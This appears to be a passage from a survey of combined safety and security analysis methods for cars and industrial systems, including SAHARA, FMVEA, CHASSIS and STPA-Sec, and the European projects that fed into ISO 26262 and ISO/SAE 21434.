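The battery analysis begins with the HARA. The hazard is that the cells overcharge and catch fire at a public charging station. The safety team rates severity S3, because a battery fire in a car park can kill, and exposure E4, because drivers charge their cars often. It rates controllability C2, because the station has its own heat alarm, which gives most people time to get away. The ratings add up to 9 (3 + 4 + 2), which makes the hazard ASIL C.

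The analysts then use STRIDE to identify a threat in which an intruder in the charging station sends the car false temperature readings. The intruder needs special equipment to use the charging protocol (R = 2) and detailed knowledge of the car's messages (K = 2). People could die, so T = 3. The high R and K lower the security level but don't affect step 5, which sends the threat to the safety team because T is above 2. A thief who reads the car's charging history invades the driver's privacy but cannot start a fire, so T is 1 or 2 and the threat stays with the security engineers.

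When the safety team receives the threat, it has to reconsider its ratings. An intruder who controls the charging station can also switch off the heat alarm, which was the only reason for rating controllability C2. Without the alarm, controllability becomes C3, the ratings add up to 10 and the hazard is ASIL D. The HARA already included the fire, but not a cause that also removes the protection the team had counted on. A team that thinks only about random faults has little reason to look for such a cause.

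If someone later sells a cheap tool for the attack, R and K fall and the security level rises, while T and the ASIL stay the same. Keeping the two ratings separate is sensible because the difficulty of an attack can change within a week without changing the consequences of a battery fire. It is less clear that raising the ASIL was the right response. Development at ASIL D brings stricter methods against faults, but these do not necessarily stop a skilled intruder. Authenticating the sender of each message is a better defence.

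Another weakness of the rule in step 5 is that someone has to choose T before the safety team sees the threat, and that person may be a security engineer. They might give a false charge display a 1 because it looks like a nuisance. The safety team would then never hear of it, even if it could lead to the car losing power in the fast lane of a motorway. A team using SAHARA would benefit from having a safety engineer present when it rates criticality.

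*strideSEA* (2025), a later method for evaluating security, criticises SAHARA on other grounds: it applies only to cars, analyses impact qualitatively, and does not lead to recommendations for particular controls. The last point is compatible with Macher and colleagues' aim, since engineers can use a security level to decide how much protection to add even if it does not specify which kind. *strideSEA* also mentions an extension of SAHARA that ranks threats with an adapted version of DREAD, another Microsoft scheme, which scores factors such as the damage an attack does and how easily someone could repeat it.

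Engineers can also work from hazards to threats. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) describes a proposal by engineers at Bosch, the car-parts supplier, to derive the threat analysis from the HARA results. The security engineers then focus on attacks that could cause a known hazard. They may miss attacks that lead to a hazard the safety team didn't list, and they still need to search separately for theft and loss of privacy.

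### What a method's authors can show with their own case

Macher and colleagues tried SAHARA themselves on a battery management system. The number of hazardous situations found beyond those from a HARA alone is a natural result to report from such a trial, but it is weak evidence for the method. SAHARA contains a complete HARA and adds a second search, so its list cannot be shorter than the HARA's. The number also depends on how finely the analysts divide situations. For example, they could count "false readings while charging at home" and "false readings while charging at a station" as one entry or two.

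A case study by a method's own developers can show that people who understand the method can apply it to a realistic system and get sensible results, but not that others would get the same results or that the additional situations it identifies matter. Testing that would require a second team that spends the same number of hours on separate safety and security analyses. A better test would give both teams a design with flaws that testers have already demonstrated, such as the Jeep's radio, and compare how many of the flaws each team finds.

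Raspotnig's group went a little further with CHASSIS, first applying it to a case from air traffic management and asking experts for their opinions. Later, in *Combined Assessment of Software Safety and Security Requirements*, they studied its use at two small to medium-sized suppliers of air traffic systems. They concluded that CHASSIS was easy to use and that handling safety and security together let people reuse techniques, information and knowledge, but that the method needed better documentation, with more detailed guidance on the process. That admission makes the favourable results somewhat more believable, although the group was evaluating its own method.

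### FMVEA and CHASSIS on the same system

*A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS as Safety and Security Co-Analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, 2015) applied both methods to an automotive system. According to Torkildson and colleagues, it compared them on six points: level of abstraction, whether a repeated analysis gives comparable results, whether analysts can reuse their material, the scope of the analysis, suitability for rating risks, and how well the method adapts when circumstances change.

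The two methods had nearly opposite strengths. A team can begin CHASSIS when a system is little more than an idea, whereas FMVEA needs at least a list of components and their connections. CHASSIS also allows scenarios that do not follow from the system model. FMVEA is largely limited to what the model contains, so if the model omits the charging station, the FMVEA table will omit it too.

Different people are more likely to reach comparable results with FMVEA than with CHASSIS. Schmittner and colleagues warned that a new group of experts repeating a CHASSIS analysis could bring new viewpoints and change the outcome. FMVEA also produces a ranking, while CHASSIS produces a list of problems and requirements, and the team must decide by other means which to deal with first.

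Schmittner had a stake in the comparison because he had helped to invent FMVEA, though the findings were not very favourable to it. Three years later, Torkildson and colleagues, who had invented neither method, provided a useful check. They applied both methods and a third, STPA-Sec, to the *Revolt*, a 1:20 scale model of a planned autonomous cargo ship. The model is three metres long and weighs 257 kilograms, and at the time people on shore still operated it remotely.

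They also recorded how many hours each method took. FMVEA took about 55, not counting any work on countermeasures. About half of that time was spent listing failure modes, threat modes and their effects. CHASSIS took 82.5, including 15 for a step that covers countermeasures. Without work on countermeasures, CHASSIS would therefore have taken between 67.5 and 82.5 hours, compared with about 55 for FMVEA. The longest task in CHASSIS was filling in the HAZOP tables, which took 20.5 hours.

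These figures are rough guides at best. The researchers carried out the FMVEA first and CHASSIS last, when they already knew the boat well, so a new team would probably need more effort for CHASSIS than they did. The analyses also differed in scope: the FMVEA concentrated on the boat's main computer, and CHASSIS on a single use case, operating and monitoring the boat remotely. Torkildson and colleagues considered a direct comparison of effort difficult.

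With FMVEA they mostly found failures of single components, such as a lost connection or an update that does not install, and attacks on them, such as jamming the wireless link. With CHASSIS they found problems in the order of events. In one, the operator starts to steer before completing the safety and security procedures, feedback from the boat arrives late, and the boat carries out the commands too late. This can happen without any part breaking, so an analyst who works through a list of parts could easily miss it.

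CHASSIS depends on a well-chosen use case, and the later steps become hard to carry out if the use case is too broad. It is also less suited to a system that combines readings from many sensors at the same moment, because its diagrams show messages one after another. Torkildson and colleagues judged none of the three methods sufficient for systems that learn, though they expected CHASSIS to do better than FMVEA because a use case stays the same whatever software is behind it.

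The boat trial also touched on an older doubt about combined analysis. In 1999 Eames and Moffett warned, in a passage that Torkildson and colleagues quote, that a unified approach "might actually hide the requirements conflicts that it aims to resolve". FMVEA gives some grounds for this worry because an analyst can fill in the failure rows and the threat rows independently. Torkildson and colleagues noted that interactions between safety and security may then go unnoticed.

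### Attacks in several stages

A more basic objection is that such methods treat an attack as happening to one component, while real intruders move from one component to the next. In the battery example, the intruder breaks into the charging station over the internet, gets into the car through the data line in the cable, and then sends false temperature readings on the car's internal network.

FMVEA scores can miss this sequence. The temperature input has a risk number of 21, partly because its reachability is only 1. The charging station is easy to reach, so its reachability is 3, but its severity is 1 because the worst direct effect of a break-in seems to be a wrong bill. Its other ratings are all 2, so the sum is 9 and the risk number is also 9. Once an intruder controls the station, he can reach the temperature input from anywhere, and the input's risk number should be 27. Neither row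 contains 27, because each component is rated as if all the others were intact.

The objection applies to SAHARA too, at least when analysts stop at a list of STRIDE threats. *ACTISM* (2024), a paper on modelling the security of cars as threats change, criticises an earlier study for using STRIDE and SAHARA without modelling attacks. CHASSIS handles this better because its misuse sequence diagrams show an attack as a series of messages, so an analyst can draw the whole route from the internet to the battery. But the analyst has to think of the route first, and the guidewords do not prompt them to connect the charging station to the cells.

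FMVEA's table has a column for effects on the whole system. A careful analyst would enter "intruder can now send messages to the car" there as an effect of breaking into the station, and then raise the reachability of everything connected to it. This works for two or three components, but a car with 70 electronic control units has 4,830 ordered pairs in which one unit could be a stepping stone to another, not counting longer routes.

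The other answer is to combine the tables with trees, in which the analyst can join several steps with an AND gate. Such trees predate all three methods. Kolb and colleagues describe a form from 2009 in which the analyst draws a fault tree and then attaches an attack tree to any basic failure that someone could also cause on purpose. Its inventors tried it on a toxic spill at a chemical plant. Max Steiner, in his dissertation, added attacks to component fault trees, which divide a large tree into modules that match the parts of the system.

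The analysis of these trees rests on minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. Chockalingam and colleagues explain how the extended component fault trees treat them. A set that contains only failures gets a probability, a set that contains only attack steps gets a rating, and a mixed set gets both. For the battery fire, suppose the car also has a cut-off relay that disconnects the battery when the voltage is too high:

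- The temperature sensor fails and the relay sticks. With probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and if the two are independent, the result is 1 in 10 million.
- An intruder breaks into the station, sends false readings and disables the relay through the same network. This set gets only a rating, say "difficult".
- An intruder breaks into the station and sends false readings, and the relay happens to stick. This set gets the pair (1 in 10,000, "moderate").

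Neither a safety team nor a security team working alone is likely to list cases like the mixed set. Keeping the two values separate also avoids the false comparison in the FMVEA table, but the engineers then have to decide whether a pair like the last one is better or worse than 1 in 10 million.

Trees also have drawbacks. Kolb and colleagues point out that the 2009 form works well for modelling an attacker who wants the accident itself, for example to shut down a factory for ransom, but less well for one who uses a fault as a way in to something else, such as setting off a fire alarm so that the doors unlock. They also note that analysts who mix failures and attacks freely in one tree can no longer study trade-offs between safety and security. Another drawback is that a tree contains only the routes that somebody has thought of.

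A reasonable compromise is to screen with a quick method and draw trees only for the worst results. Torkildson and colleagues similarly suggest finding hazards with CHASSIS or STPA-Sec and then ranking some of them with FMVEA. Later researchers have mostly tried to build the trees into the method from the start. *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security*, by Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues, does this for cars. *Using Attack and Failure Propagation Analysis for Context-Aware Security Control Suggestions*, by Trentinaglia, Koch and Bodden, uses cut sets to suggest protective measures, one of the things SAHARA lacked. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* combines a HARA and a TARA in one process, with trees that show both how faults spread and which paths an attacker could take. Its developers tested it on the automatic emergency brake of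 their own experimental vehicle, and it has not yet had an independent trial like the one FMVEA and CHASSIS received on the boat.

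## STPA-Sec: analysing control instead of components, from 2013

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for safety. The analyst starts with commands, such as "open the vent" or "apply the brakes", and works out when giving or withholding each one would be dangerous. SAHARA starts with hazards instead, and FMVEA with parts that can fail. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended STPA to attacks under the name STPA-Sec.

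Leveson was interested in security before STPA-Sec. She supervised Laracy's thesis on US air transport, *A systems-theoretic security model for large scale, complex systems*. Laracy argued that the usual security models borrow assumptions from reliability theory and economics that do not hold for attackers.

### Accidents as failures of control

STPA rests on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Users of fault trees and FMEA treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and causes the next to fail. In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system did not keep it within safe limits. A part may have broken, but working parts can also interact badly. Suppose the operator of a chemical reactor closes a vent because the pressure display runs a minute behind. The vessel bursts even though the display meets its specification,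 the valve responds correctly and the operator follows the procedure.

The analyst describes the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also needs a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. For a computer that brakes a car in an emergency, the process model includes the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle ahead. If the model is wrong, a controller that is working correctly can still take the wrong action. The result is the same whether a sensor froze or an intruder forged its reading, which is why the theory appealed to people working on security.

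Control loops also exist above the machine. For example, managers control operators through procedures and get reports back. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* therefore calls for requirements at every level, including operations and management.

### The four steps, applied to a reactor vent

Young and Leveson designed STPA-Sec for a team of security specialists, operations staff and experts on the system. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) describes its four steps, which are almost the same as STPA's. The reactor used earlier to explain IEC 61508 can illustrate them. Its controller shuts off the inflow of chemicals and opens a vent when the reactor overheats. The further details here are invented.

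In the first step, the team lists unacceptable losses, such as deaths, a wrecked plant or months without production, and then the system states that could lead to them under the worst conditions. These states are called hazards in STPA and vulnerabilities in STPA-Sec. Here they include pressure above the vessel's limit and toxic vapour where people are working. For each state, the team writes a constraint that rules it out, such as that the pressure must stay below the limit.

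The second step is to draw the control structure. The controller commands the inflow valve and the vent, and receives temperature and pressure readings. An operator sees the same readings on a screen and can open the vent by hand. A maintenance engineer can change the pressure limit stored in the controller.

In the third step, the team checks each control action for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "open the vent", the entries might be:

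| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The pressure passes the limit and the vent stays shut |
| Given when it does harm | The vent opens while people are working beside its outlet |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The vent opens only after the vessel has begun to crack |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The vent closes while the pressure is still too high |

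In the fourth step, the team looks for scenarios that would explain each entry. The vent might stay shut because a sensor has frozen or because the engineer typed the limit in the wrong unit. Here STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. An intruder might send false readings or raise the limit from the engineer's laptop. The team also considers correct commands from the controller that have no effect because the valve has stuck or someone has blocked the message.

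A spring-loaded relief valve, which the pressure pushes open, would protect the vessel in all these scenarios because it uses no data. It would not help against an intruder who opens the vent to release toxic vapour. The team could add a pressure switch that blocks the vent command at normal pressure, but a faulty switch might keep the vent shut in an emergency. This is the same conflict as with the fire door, and the table helps the team see it because it lists both dangers under the same command.

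### Losses first, threats later

Young and Leveson argued that security specialists, like safety specialists, are there to prevent losses. They wanted analysts to study the structure that let the system become vulnerable, instead of treating the threat as the immediate cause of a loss. Yu and colleagues support this approach because nobody can detect every new threat in time, whereas removing one vulnerability may stop several threats, including unknown ones. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), Leveson proposed a single definition covering both fields and objected to reducing security to protecting information and keeping intruders out.

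The relief valve supports this view, since it would work against an attack that nobody has thought of. Starting from losses also avoids the problem with attack probabilities that Nigam and colleagues described, because the analyst assumes the worst conditions instead of estimating how likely an attack is.

The castle comparison helps the argument less than it seems to, because a builder needs to know whether the enemy will bring ladders or cannon before deciding how thick to make the walls. IEC 62443 defines its security levels by type of attacker for much the same reason. Anyone with a limited budget has to consider attackers eventually, and STPA-Sec only postpones this until the last step.

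The Jeep is a harder test. A team starting from losses would write down a fatal crash, then a car that does not slow when the driver brakes, and then draw the driver, the brake controller, the brakes and the sensors. They would probably leave out the radio, because it has no part in braking. A thorough analyst who wondered how a false command could reach the brake controller might still find the radio, but would need a plan of the car's network. An analyst who started with everything an outsider can reach would find it almost at once. For connected products, it seems wise to start one search from losses and another from what outsiders can reach.

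The list of losses also depends on who writes it. In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) addressed this by holding sessions with stakeholders, which they called the War Room, before the STPA-Sec analysis. They tried both steps on a real system, which Yu and colleagues identify as a small reconnaissance drone. The people who depend on a drone's pictures may well name losses that its engineers would miss.

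Large organisations have taken an interest in these methods. The US Air Force chose a version of STPA-Sec that William Young had modified as the standard mission analysis for its new cyber defence teams, according to the Sustainability Leaders Network's biographical page, *William Young*. In the *STPA Handbook*, published in 2018, Leveson and John Thomas thank people at Ford, General Motors and Boeing, and members of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to learn about STPA-Sec after a project on STPA that did not cover cybersecurity. This interest suggests that engineers find the approach usable, but it is poor evidence that they find more problems with it.

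There are fewer direct comparisons. Yu and colleagues cite one by Wei and Madnick (2018), who analysed wireless software updates for cars with both STPA-Sec and CHASSIS. They identified more hazards with STPA-Sec, but CHASSIS was better for tracking information through its life cycle. As with SAHARA, finding more hazards is weak evidence that a method is better.

### Missing attackers, missing secrets and no ranking

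In 2016, Christoph Schmittner, a co-inventor of FMVEA, examined the weaknesses of STPA-Sec with Zhendong Ma and Peter Puschner. According to a summary by Yu and colleagues, the study found that STPA-Sec gives analysts too little guidance on deliberate causes, leaves out data exchanges that are not directly part of controlling the process, and does not cover properties such as confidentiality.

The lack of guidance affects the fourth step. STPA prompts the analyst to consider missing or wrong feedback, which works well for faults such as a loose wire. It does not prompt the analyst to consider where an intruder could get in, what they would need to know, or which systems they would have to pass through. A team with an experienced security engineer will think of these things anyway, but a team of safety engineers may write only "attacker falsifies the reading".

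STPA-Sec can miss breaches of confidentiality earlier in the analysis, because its third step examines only control actions. Suppose a competitor copies the reactor's temperature readings to work out the recipe. The team can list "loss of trade secrets" in the first step, but it will find nothing wrong in the third, since every control action is correct. The same applies to a car that drives correctly while reporting its owner's movements to a stranger.

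Another common complaint is that STPA-Sec does not rank its results. A system with 20 control actions has 80 combinations to check before anyone starts on scenarios, and each unsafe action may have several causes. Since the analyst always assumes the worst case, the resulting list gives a manager little help in deciding what to fix first. For the physical protection of nuclear sites, Sandt, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, has proposed ranking items by how often they appear in the STPA results. This is easy and requires no guesses about attackers, but an item that appears in many scenarios is not necessarily easy to attack.

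### STPA-SafeSec and the data-flow extension

In 2017 Ivo Friedberg and colleagues published STPA-SafeSec, which merges STPA and STPA-Sec into a single analysis. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes two changes: analysts write security constraints alongside the safety constraints, and they map the abstract control structure onto the real components and networks. For the Jeep, the map would show the brake command on a network that the radio is also attached to. Once analysts know which components matter, they can also apply ordinary security techniques to them.

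Kolb and colleagues list synchronous islanding as the trial case for this line of work. In synchronous islanding, a section of the electricity grid runs on its own but stays in step with the main grid, so that operators can reconnect it without damage. It suits the method because the same command, closing the breaker between the two grids, can be harmless or destructive depending on when it is given. The results described possible hazards without numbers, so the ranking problem remained.

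In 2020, Yu and colleagues proposed STPA-DFSec, a version of STPA-Sec that addresses its neglect of information. Analysts draw functions, such as encrypting or transmitting data, and the flows between them, instead of controllers and commands. They use confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts when listing vulnerabilities. For each function, they consider what happens if it does not run, runs under the wrong conditions or runs at the wrong time. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the computing resources and the communication links.

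Yu and colleagues used both STPA-DFSec and STPA-Sec to analyse a system for locking and unlocking a car with a smartphone, which also involves a cloud server and a controller in the door. Every STPA-Sec scenario had a counterpart in the STPA-DFSec analysis, which also contained some new ones, such as an attacker keeping a processor so busy that a function finishes too late. STPA-Sec connected problems more closely to particular uses, such as when a falsified screen tricks a driver into sending the wrong command. Yu and colleagues recommend STPA-DFSec where data are the main asset, and STPA-Sec where the main concern is providing a service securely.

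The same people carried out both analyses. Yu and colleagues consider the results comparable for that reason, but accept that it may also have affected the results, and they planned trials with other groups. The STPA-Sec analysis also reused the losses and vulnerabilities from the STPA-DFSec analysis, including the leak of sensitive information. An STPA-Sec team starting afresh would not have had the confidentiality prompt and might have missed the leak, so the comparison could understate the advantage of following the data.

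### From unsafe commands to ASILs

The standards that car makers follow require ratings, which gave them another reason to hesitate over STPA. In *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a team mainly from Shanghai University (2024) added a rating stage and applied the whole method to automatic emergency braking. The team identified six unsafe braking commands from the car and four unsafe braking actions by the driver. In one scenario, which includes a malfunction, the dashboard wrongly shows that the assistance system is working, and the driver believes it and does not brake.

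The team examined one of the car's commands in detail, braking when the road ahead is clear. It drew a tree with this command at the top and the components that could cause it below. Each component branches into ordinary failure and the relevant STRIDE threats, and each threat branches into the steps an attacker would take. One branch leads from the car's wireless connection through its communications unit to the brake controller. The tree supplies much of the guidance on deliberate causes that Schmittner and his co-authors had found lacking.

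ISO/SAE 21434 offers a points scheme for rating attacks, in which harder attacks score more points. The team gave this attack 1 point for time (up to a week), 7 for sensitive knowledge of the system, 6 for expert skill, 1 for easy access and 0 for equipment, since a laptop is enough. The total of 15 falls in the medium band, which the team codes as an attack feasibility of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The team rated severity 2, because a car behind might run into the braking car, and controllability 3.

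The team then looked up the three ratings in a table. The table amounts to a short formula:

risk level = controllability + severity + attack feasibility − 2

Negative results become 0, and results above 7 are beyond the normally acceptable level. Here the result is 3 + 2 + 3 − 2 = 6, which a second table converts to ASIL C and to 4 on the five-point security risk scale of ISO/SAE 21434.

The formula omits exposure. This is defensible for attacks, because an attacker can wait for the right driving situation, and the team uses an ordinary HARA for purely accidental scenarios. But calling the result an ASIL causes a problem. If someone published a tool that raised the attack feasibility from 3 to 4, the risk level would rise to 7 and the ASIL from C to D, although the brakes would be no more likely to fail. SAHARA avoids this by keeping the difficulty of an attack out of the ASIL.

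Severity causes a larger error, because the team takes the highest of four ratings, for safety, money, operation and privacy. Suppose a theft of location data injures nobody but has a privacy rating of 3. If the driver can do nothing about it and the attack feasibility is 3, the risk level is 3 + 3 + 3 − 2 = 7, or ASIL D. Under ISO 26262, an event that cannot injure anyone gets no ASIL. The developers say that other teams may change the table, and the obvious change is to use only the safety rating when calculating an ASIL.

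Confidentiality is again easy to overlook in the analysis. The team lists the leak of sensitive data among its losses but then analyses only the unsafe commands, because their causes usually include the causes of security problems. None of the braking commands leads to a data leak, so the team doesn't analyse that loss further in the worked example.

The case study is more convincing on conflicts. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* has a table that compares four security measures, including encryption and intrusion detection, with three requirements for short delays, and marks six of the twelve pairs as conflicts. Engineers who have this table at the concept stage can allow for the delay before they fix the braking distance. The comparison with other methods is weaker because it only tabulates their properties. The team rates its own method as high in complexity and FMEA and attack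 trees as low, but does not count what each method would find if applied to the same brake.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) also moved away from STPA, objecting in *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* that it has no quantitative rating of severity. Their own method covers malfunctions, attacks and cases where a system works as designed but not well enough, and they illustrate it on adaptive cruise control. To decide which systems to analyse first, they draw up a grid of failures and unsafe manoeuvres, entering a 1 where a failure leads directly to a manoeuvre and a 0 everywhere else. The system's safety value is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because every entry is 0 or 1, this equals the square root of the number of ones.

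With nine ones, the value is 3. If a more thorough analyst splits each failure into four, there are 36 ones and the value doubles to 6, although the car is the same. Sun and colleagues want their results to allow objective comparisons between systems, but comparing systems by this value would require a rule on how finely to divide the failures.

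## European research projects and what industry took from them

Engineers can use the methods described so far to analyse a system, but a company also has to decide who does each analysis and when to combine the results. Between 2008 and 2021, seven European research projects worked on parts of this problem. Companies, universities and research institutes ran them together, mostly for about three years each, with money from the European Union, national governments or both.

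The two programmes that funded most of these projects required every proposal to include contributions to standards, according to *Final Standardization Report and Outlook* (Schoitsch, El Salloum and Armengaud, 2017). This requirement helps explain how research results reached the standards committees, but it also gave participants a reason to overstate their influence.

### From EVITA to EMC2

EVITA (2008 to 2011) dealt with security inside the car. It produced the risk method that J3061 later included and a design for a hardware security module. This module is a protected part of a chip that stores cryptographic keys and checks messages. It came in full, medium and light versions, and chip makers have since used these names to describe their own products.

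SESAMO (2012 to 2015) dealt with safety and security together. Pomante, Muttillo and colleagues (2019), in *The AQUAS ECSEL Project Aggregated Quality Assurance for Systems*, list one of its papers among the first systematic studies of how safety and security requirements interact. SESAMO's researchers proposed a separate development phase to resolve conflicts and merge the requirements. MERGE (2012 to 2016) worked on similar questions. Pomante and colleagues credit it with several publications and a report, but not with a tool or a change to a standard. Of the seven projects, it is the hardest to trace in later practice.

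EMC2 (2014 to 2017), led by the chip maker Infineon, was much broader. It mainly studied how functions with different safety requirements can share a multi-core processor, and co-engineering was only one part of the project. The Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) developed that part and, as Schmittner and colleagues report, demonstrated it on the control system of a hybrid powertrain from AVL, the company that had helped create SAHARA. When J3061 appeared during the project, participants immediately began applying it to their automotive examples.

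Pomante and colleagues criticise these early projects for mostly handling security case by case and for neglecting performance, such as how fast a system responds. The next two projects looked for procedures that would work for more than one product.

### AMASS and the search for shared work

AMASS (2016 to 2019) aimed to lower the cost of certifying products that change quickly, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results. One way to do this is to reuse work that a company's safety and security processes share, such as the system definition and many supporting procedures and templates.

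*Co-engineering of Safety and Security Life Cycles for Engineering of Automotive Systems* (Bramberger, Martin and colleagues, 2019) shows how to combine the safety and security life cycles. Engineers first enter every activity that ISO 26262 or J3061 might require into EPF Composer, an open-source program for describing work processes. They mark which activities safety and security can share and which depend on the project. A joint risk analysis then gives an ASIL and a security risk level. Engineers use these two values to select the project's activities in a second program, BVR Tool, and check the selection against rules taken from the standards. One rule requires a project at ASIL C or D to include the methods that ISO 26262 highly recommends.

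Bramberger and colleagues tried this on a fleet of model cars that drive in a platoon and coordinate by radio. In their scenario, an attacker adds code that overloads the processor in a car's communications unit. The radio link then fails, and the platoon can no longer function. The analysis used EVITA's risk method and gave ASIL B and security risk level 4. The engineers removed fault trees because ISO 26262 does not highly recommend them at ASIL B. They kept FMEA, which the standard requires at every ASIL, and combined it with FMVEA to cover attacks.

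A successful check shows that the planned process contains the activities the rules require, but not that anyone will carry them out well. Because people write the rules, the check would also never catch a clause they had misread. The amount of shared work also depends on how broadly the engineers define "shared". Bramberger and colleagues count methods as shared if they serve the same goal, even if the methods differ. They also concede that the security risk level measures only risk and is a poor guide to how rigorous the security work should be.

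*In Search of Synergies in a Multi-Concern Development Lifecycle* (Skoglund, Warg and Sangchoolie, 2018) examined more directly how much work the safety and security processes share. Its case was a highway autopilot's positioning unit, which combines satellite signals, correction data from the internet and data from the car's own motion sensors. The autopilot may activate only on certified roads. If it activated elsewhere, nobody could predict its behaviour, so the team rated the hazard S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D.

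The matching security goal is to protect the data that tell the car whether the road is certified. The team gave it cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) 3, the second-highest grade in the draft security standard they used. The safety goal depends on the security goal, because someone who can falsify the position can switch the autopilot on anywhere. Skoglund and colleagues then went through the two processes stage by stage:

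| Part of the work | What safety and security engineers could share |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | The schedule, though the HARA and the TARA remained separate analyses |
| Requirements | Links between the goals, with no saving in labour |
| Protective measures | Only encryption, which can also protect against accidental data corruption |
| Test environments | All of them, from computer simulation to the complete vehicle |
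| Purposes of testing | Most of the work for four of the five purposes; for the fifth, testing protective mechanisms, it depended on the mechanism and the tester |
| Test techniques | Some of them, depending on the testers' skills |

Safety and security overlap more in testing because most of the tests that the standards require check general quality, such as whether the software meets its specification and copes with heavy load. Safety testers also use fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. Security testers can adapt this technique by injecting an attack instead. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, still requires security expertise.

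The result rests on one component and the first working draft of ISO/SAE 21434. Skoglund and colleagues compared models of the two processes and did not record hours, so "large" and "small" are not based on measurements. They deliberately used no special co-engineering methods, to give later work a baseline. Still, the result is plausible, and it suggests that a company is unlikely to save much labour by combining its safety and security work at the design stage. The case for co-engineering there is instead that engineers are less likely to miss a conflict that would force an expensive redesign later.

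### Interaction points in AQUAS

AQUAS (2017 to 2020) developed a procedure for finding such conflicts. Thales Alenia Space, whose Spanish branch led the project, promised on its web page *AQUAS* that the project would change how engineers design critical systems. The procedure is more modest, since companies keep their separate safety and security teams, as J3061 allowed, and bring them together at "interaction points". Favaro, Mazzini and colleagues (2018), in *AQUAS*, use this term for both the joint activity and the moment in a product's life when it takes place.

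Suppose a company is developing an automatic train brake whose controller repeats its calculations every 10 milliseconds (the figures here are invented). The security team wants the controller to verify the sender of every message, and everyone has agreed to allow up to 1 millisecond of each cycle for this. The check the programmers write takes 1.6 milliseconds.

Each team first puts its own results in order, at what Pomante and colleagues call a consolidation point. The safety engineers confirm how quickly the brake must respond, the security engineers confirm which attacks the check has to stop, and the performance engineers measure the delay. Specialists from all three teams then meet and work from a common model of the system. Each team has already derived from it the model it needs for its own analysis, such as a fault tree or a calculation of waiting times.

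These documents can leave out important details. Favaro and colleagues give the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws that came from the internal design of processors. Engineers who buy a processor would normally ignore that design. The teams may therefore need to add information about bought-in parts before they can trust the analysis.

The joint analysis can range from a discussion to a mathematical model that compares several designs. For the brake, the teams need to know whether the remaining 8.4 milliseconds are enough for the other calculations. If they are, the teams can accept the longer check and record the new limit. If not, they might choose a faster check or a faster processor, or return to an earlier stage and change the architecture. If no affordable design satisfies both requirements, the company has to renegotiate them with its customer. After any redesign, the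 specialists meet again to check that the problem is gone.

Favaro and colleagues expect the specialists to reach a recommendation or decision by discussing the trade-offs, but do not say who decides if they cannot agree. A mathematical model helps only if both sides accept how it weighs a slower brake against an easier attack. Pomante and colleagues mention that a dedicated co-engineering team could do the joint analysis. A company that keeps separate departments would be wise to name someone above both who can settle disputes.

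The company also has to decide how often the teams should meet. If the teams never meet, engineers can only build in generous safety margins and hope that the product passes its tests. Margins that are larger than necessary are wasteful, and setting them too low is expensive. But frequent meetings waste time in projects where no conflict arises. If ten meetings take five working days each and a late redesign takes 200, the meetings save time overall only if they prevent a redesign in more than one project in four.

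Favaro and colleagues therefore recommend holding both scheduled meetings and meetings triggered by particular events. The brake's slow security check would be one such event. Another would be the discovery of a new vulnerability, after which the security team wants a change that might break one of the safety team's assumptions. A third would be a safety engineer realising that the security team approved a design without seeing an important part of it. Event-triggered meetings make the procedure more useful after a product's release, when nobody can schedule the discovery of a flaw.

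AQUAS tried the procedure on products from air traffic management, medical devices, rail, industrial automation and space. According to CORDIS, the specialists who supplied the analysis techniques were to define each planned interaction point with the company that owned the product, and City, University of London was to coordinate. CORDIS's *Aggregated Quality Assurance for Systems*, the project's final summary, claims that the procedure reveals conflicts earlier and that the reduction in risk outweighs the cost of adopting it. However, the project was judging its own procedure, and the summary gives no figures, although Pomante and colleagues had promised to collect data on savings and share them widely.

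### How the ideas reached the committees

The projects' clearest influence on standards came through AIT, whose staff worked on several of them and sat on the standards committees. In October 2014 a group from the IEC's committee for industrial automation met in Frankfurt to discuss coordinating safety and security. Erwin Schoitsch of AIT presented work from SESAMO, EMC2 and a third project, Arrowhead. Three months later AIT took some of the ideas to the group revising ISO 26262. AIT proposed that engineers consider cybersecurity in the hazard analysis and throughout the safety life cycle, and that they add a phase for resolving conflicts between requirements, much as the SESAMO researchers had suggested.

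By May 2017, according to Schoitsch and colleagues, the draft second edition of ISO 26262 contained contributions from EMC2 participants on the interface between safety and cybersecurity. AIT helped to develop the approach to this interface and belonged to the task group that wrote the annex on it. AIT then helped to study that approach further in AQUAS.

AIT may not have originated the idea, however. J3061, which SAE had nearly finished before AIT made its proposal, already provided for planned communication between separate teams. EMC2's participants probably did more to bring the idea into ISO 26262 than to invent it. AIT had preferred closer integration than the standard adopted. Skoglund and co-workers later complained that the 2018 edition acknowledges the dependence on cybersecurity but gives little guidance on a practical process.

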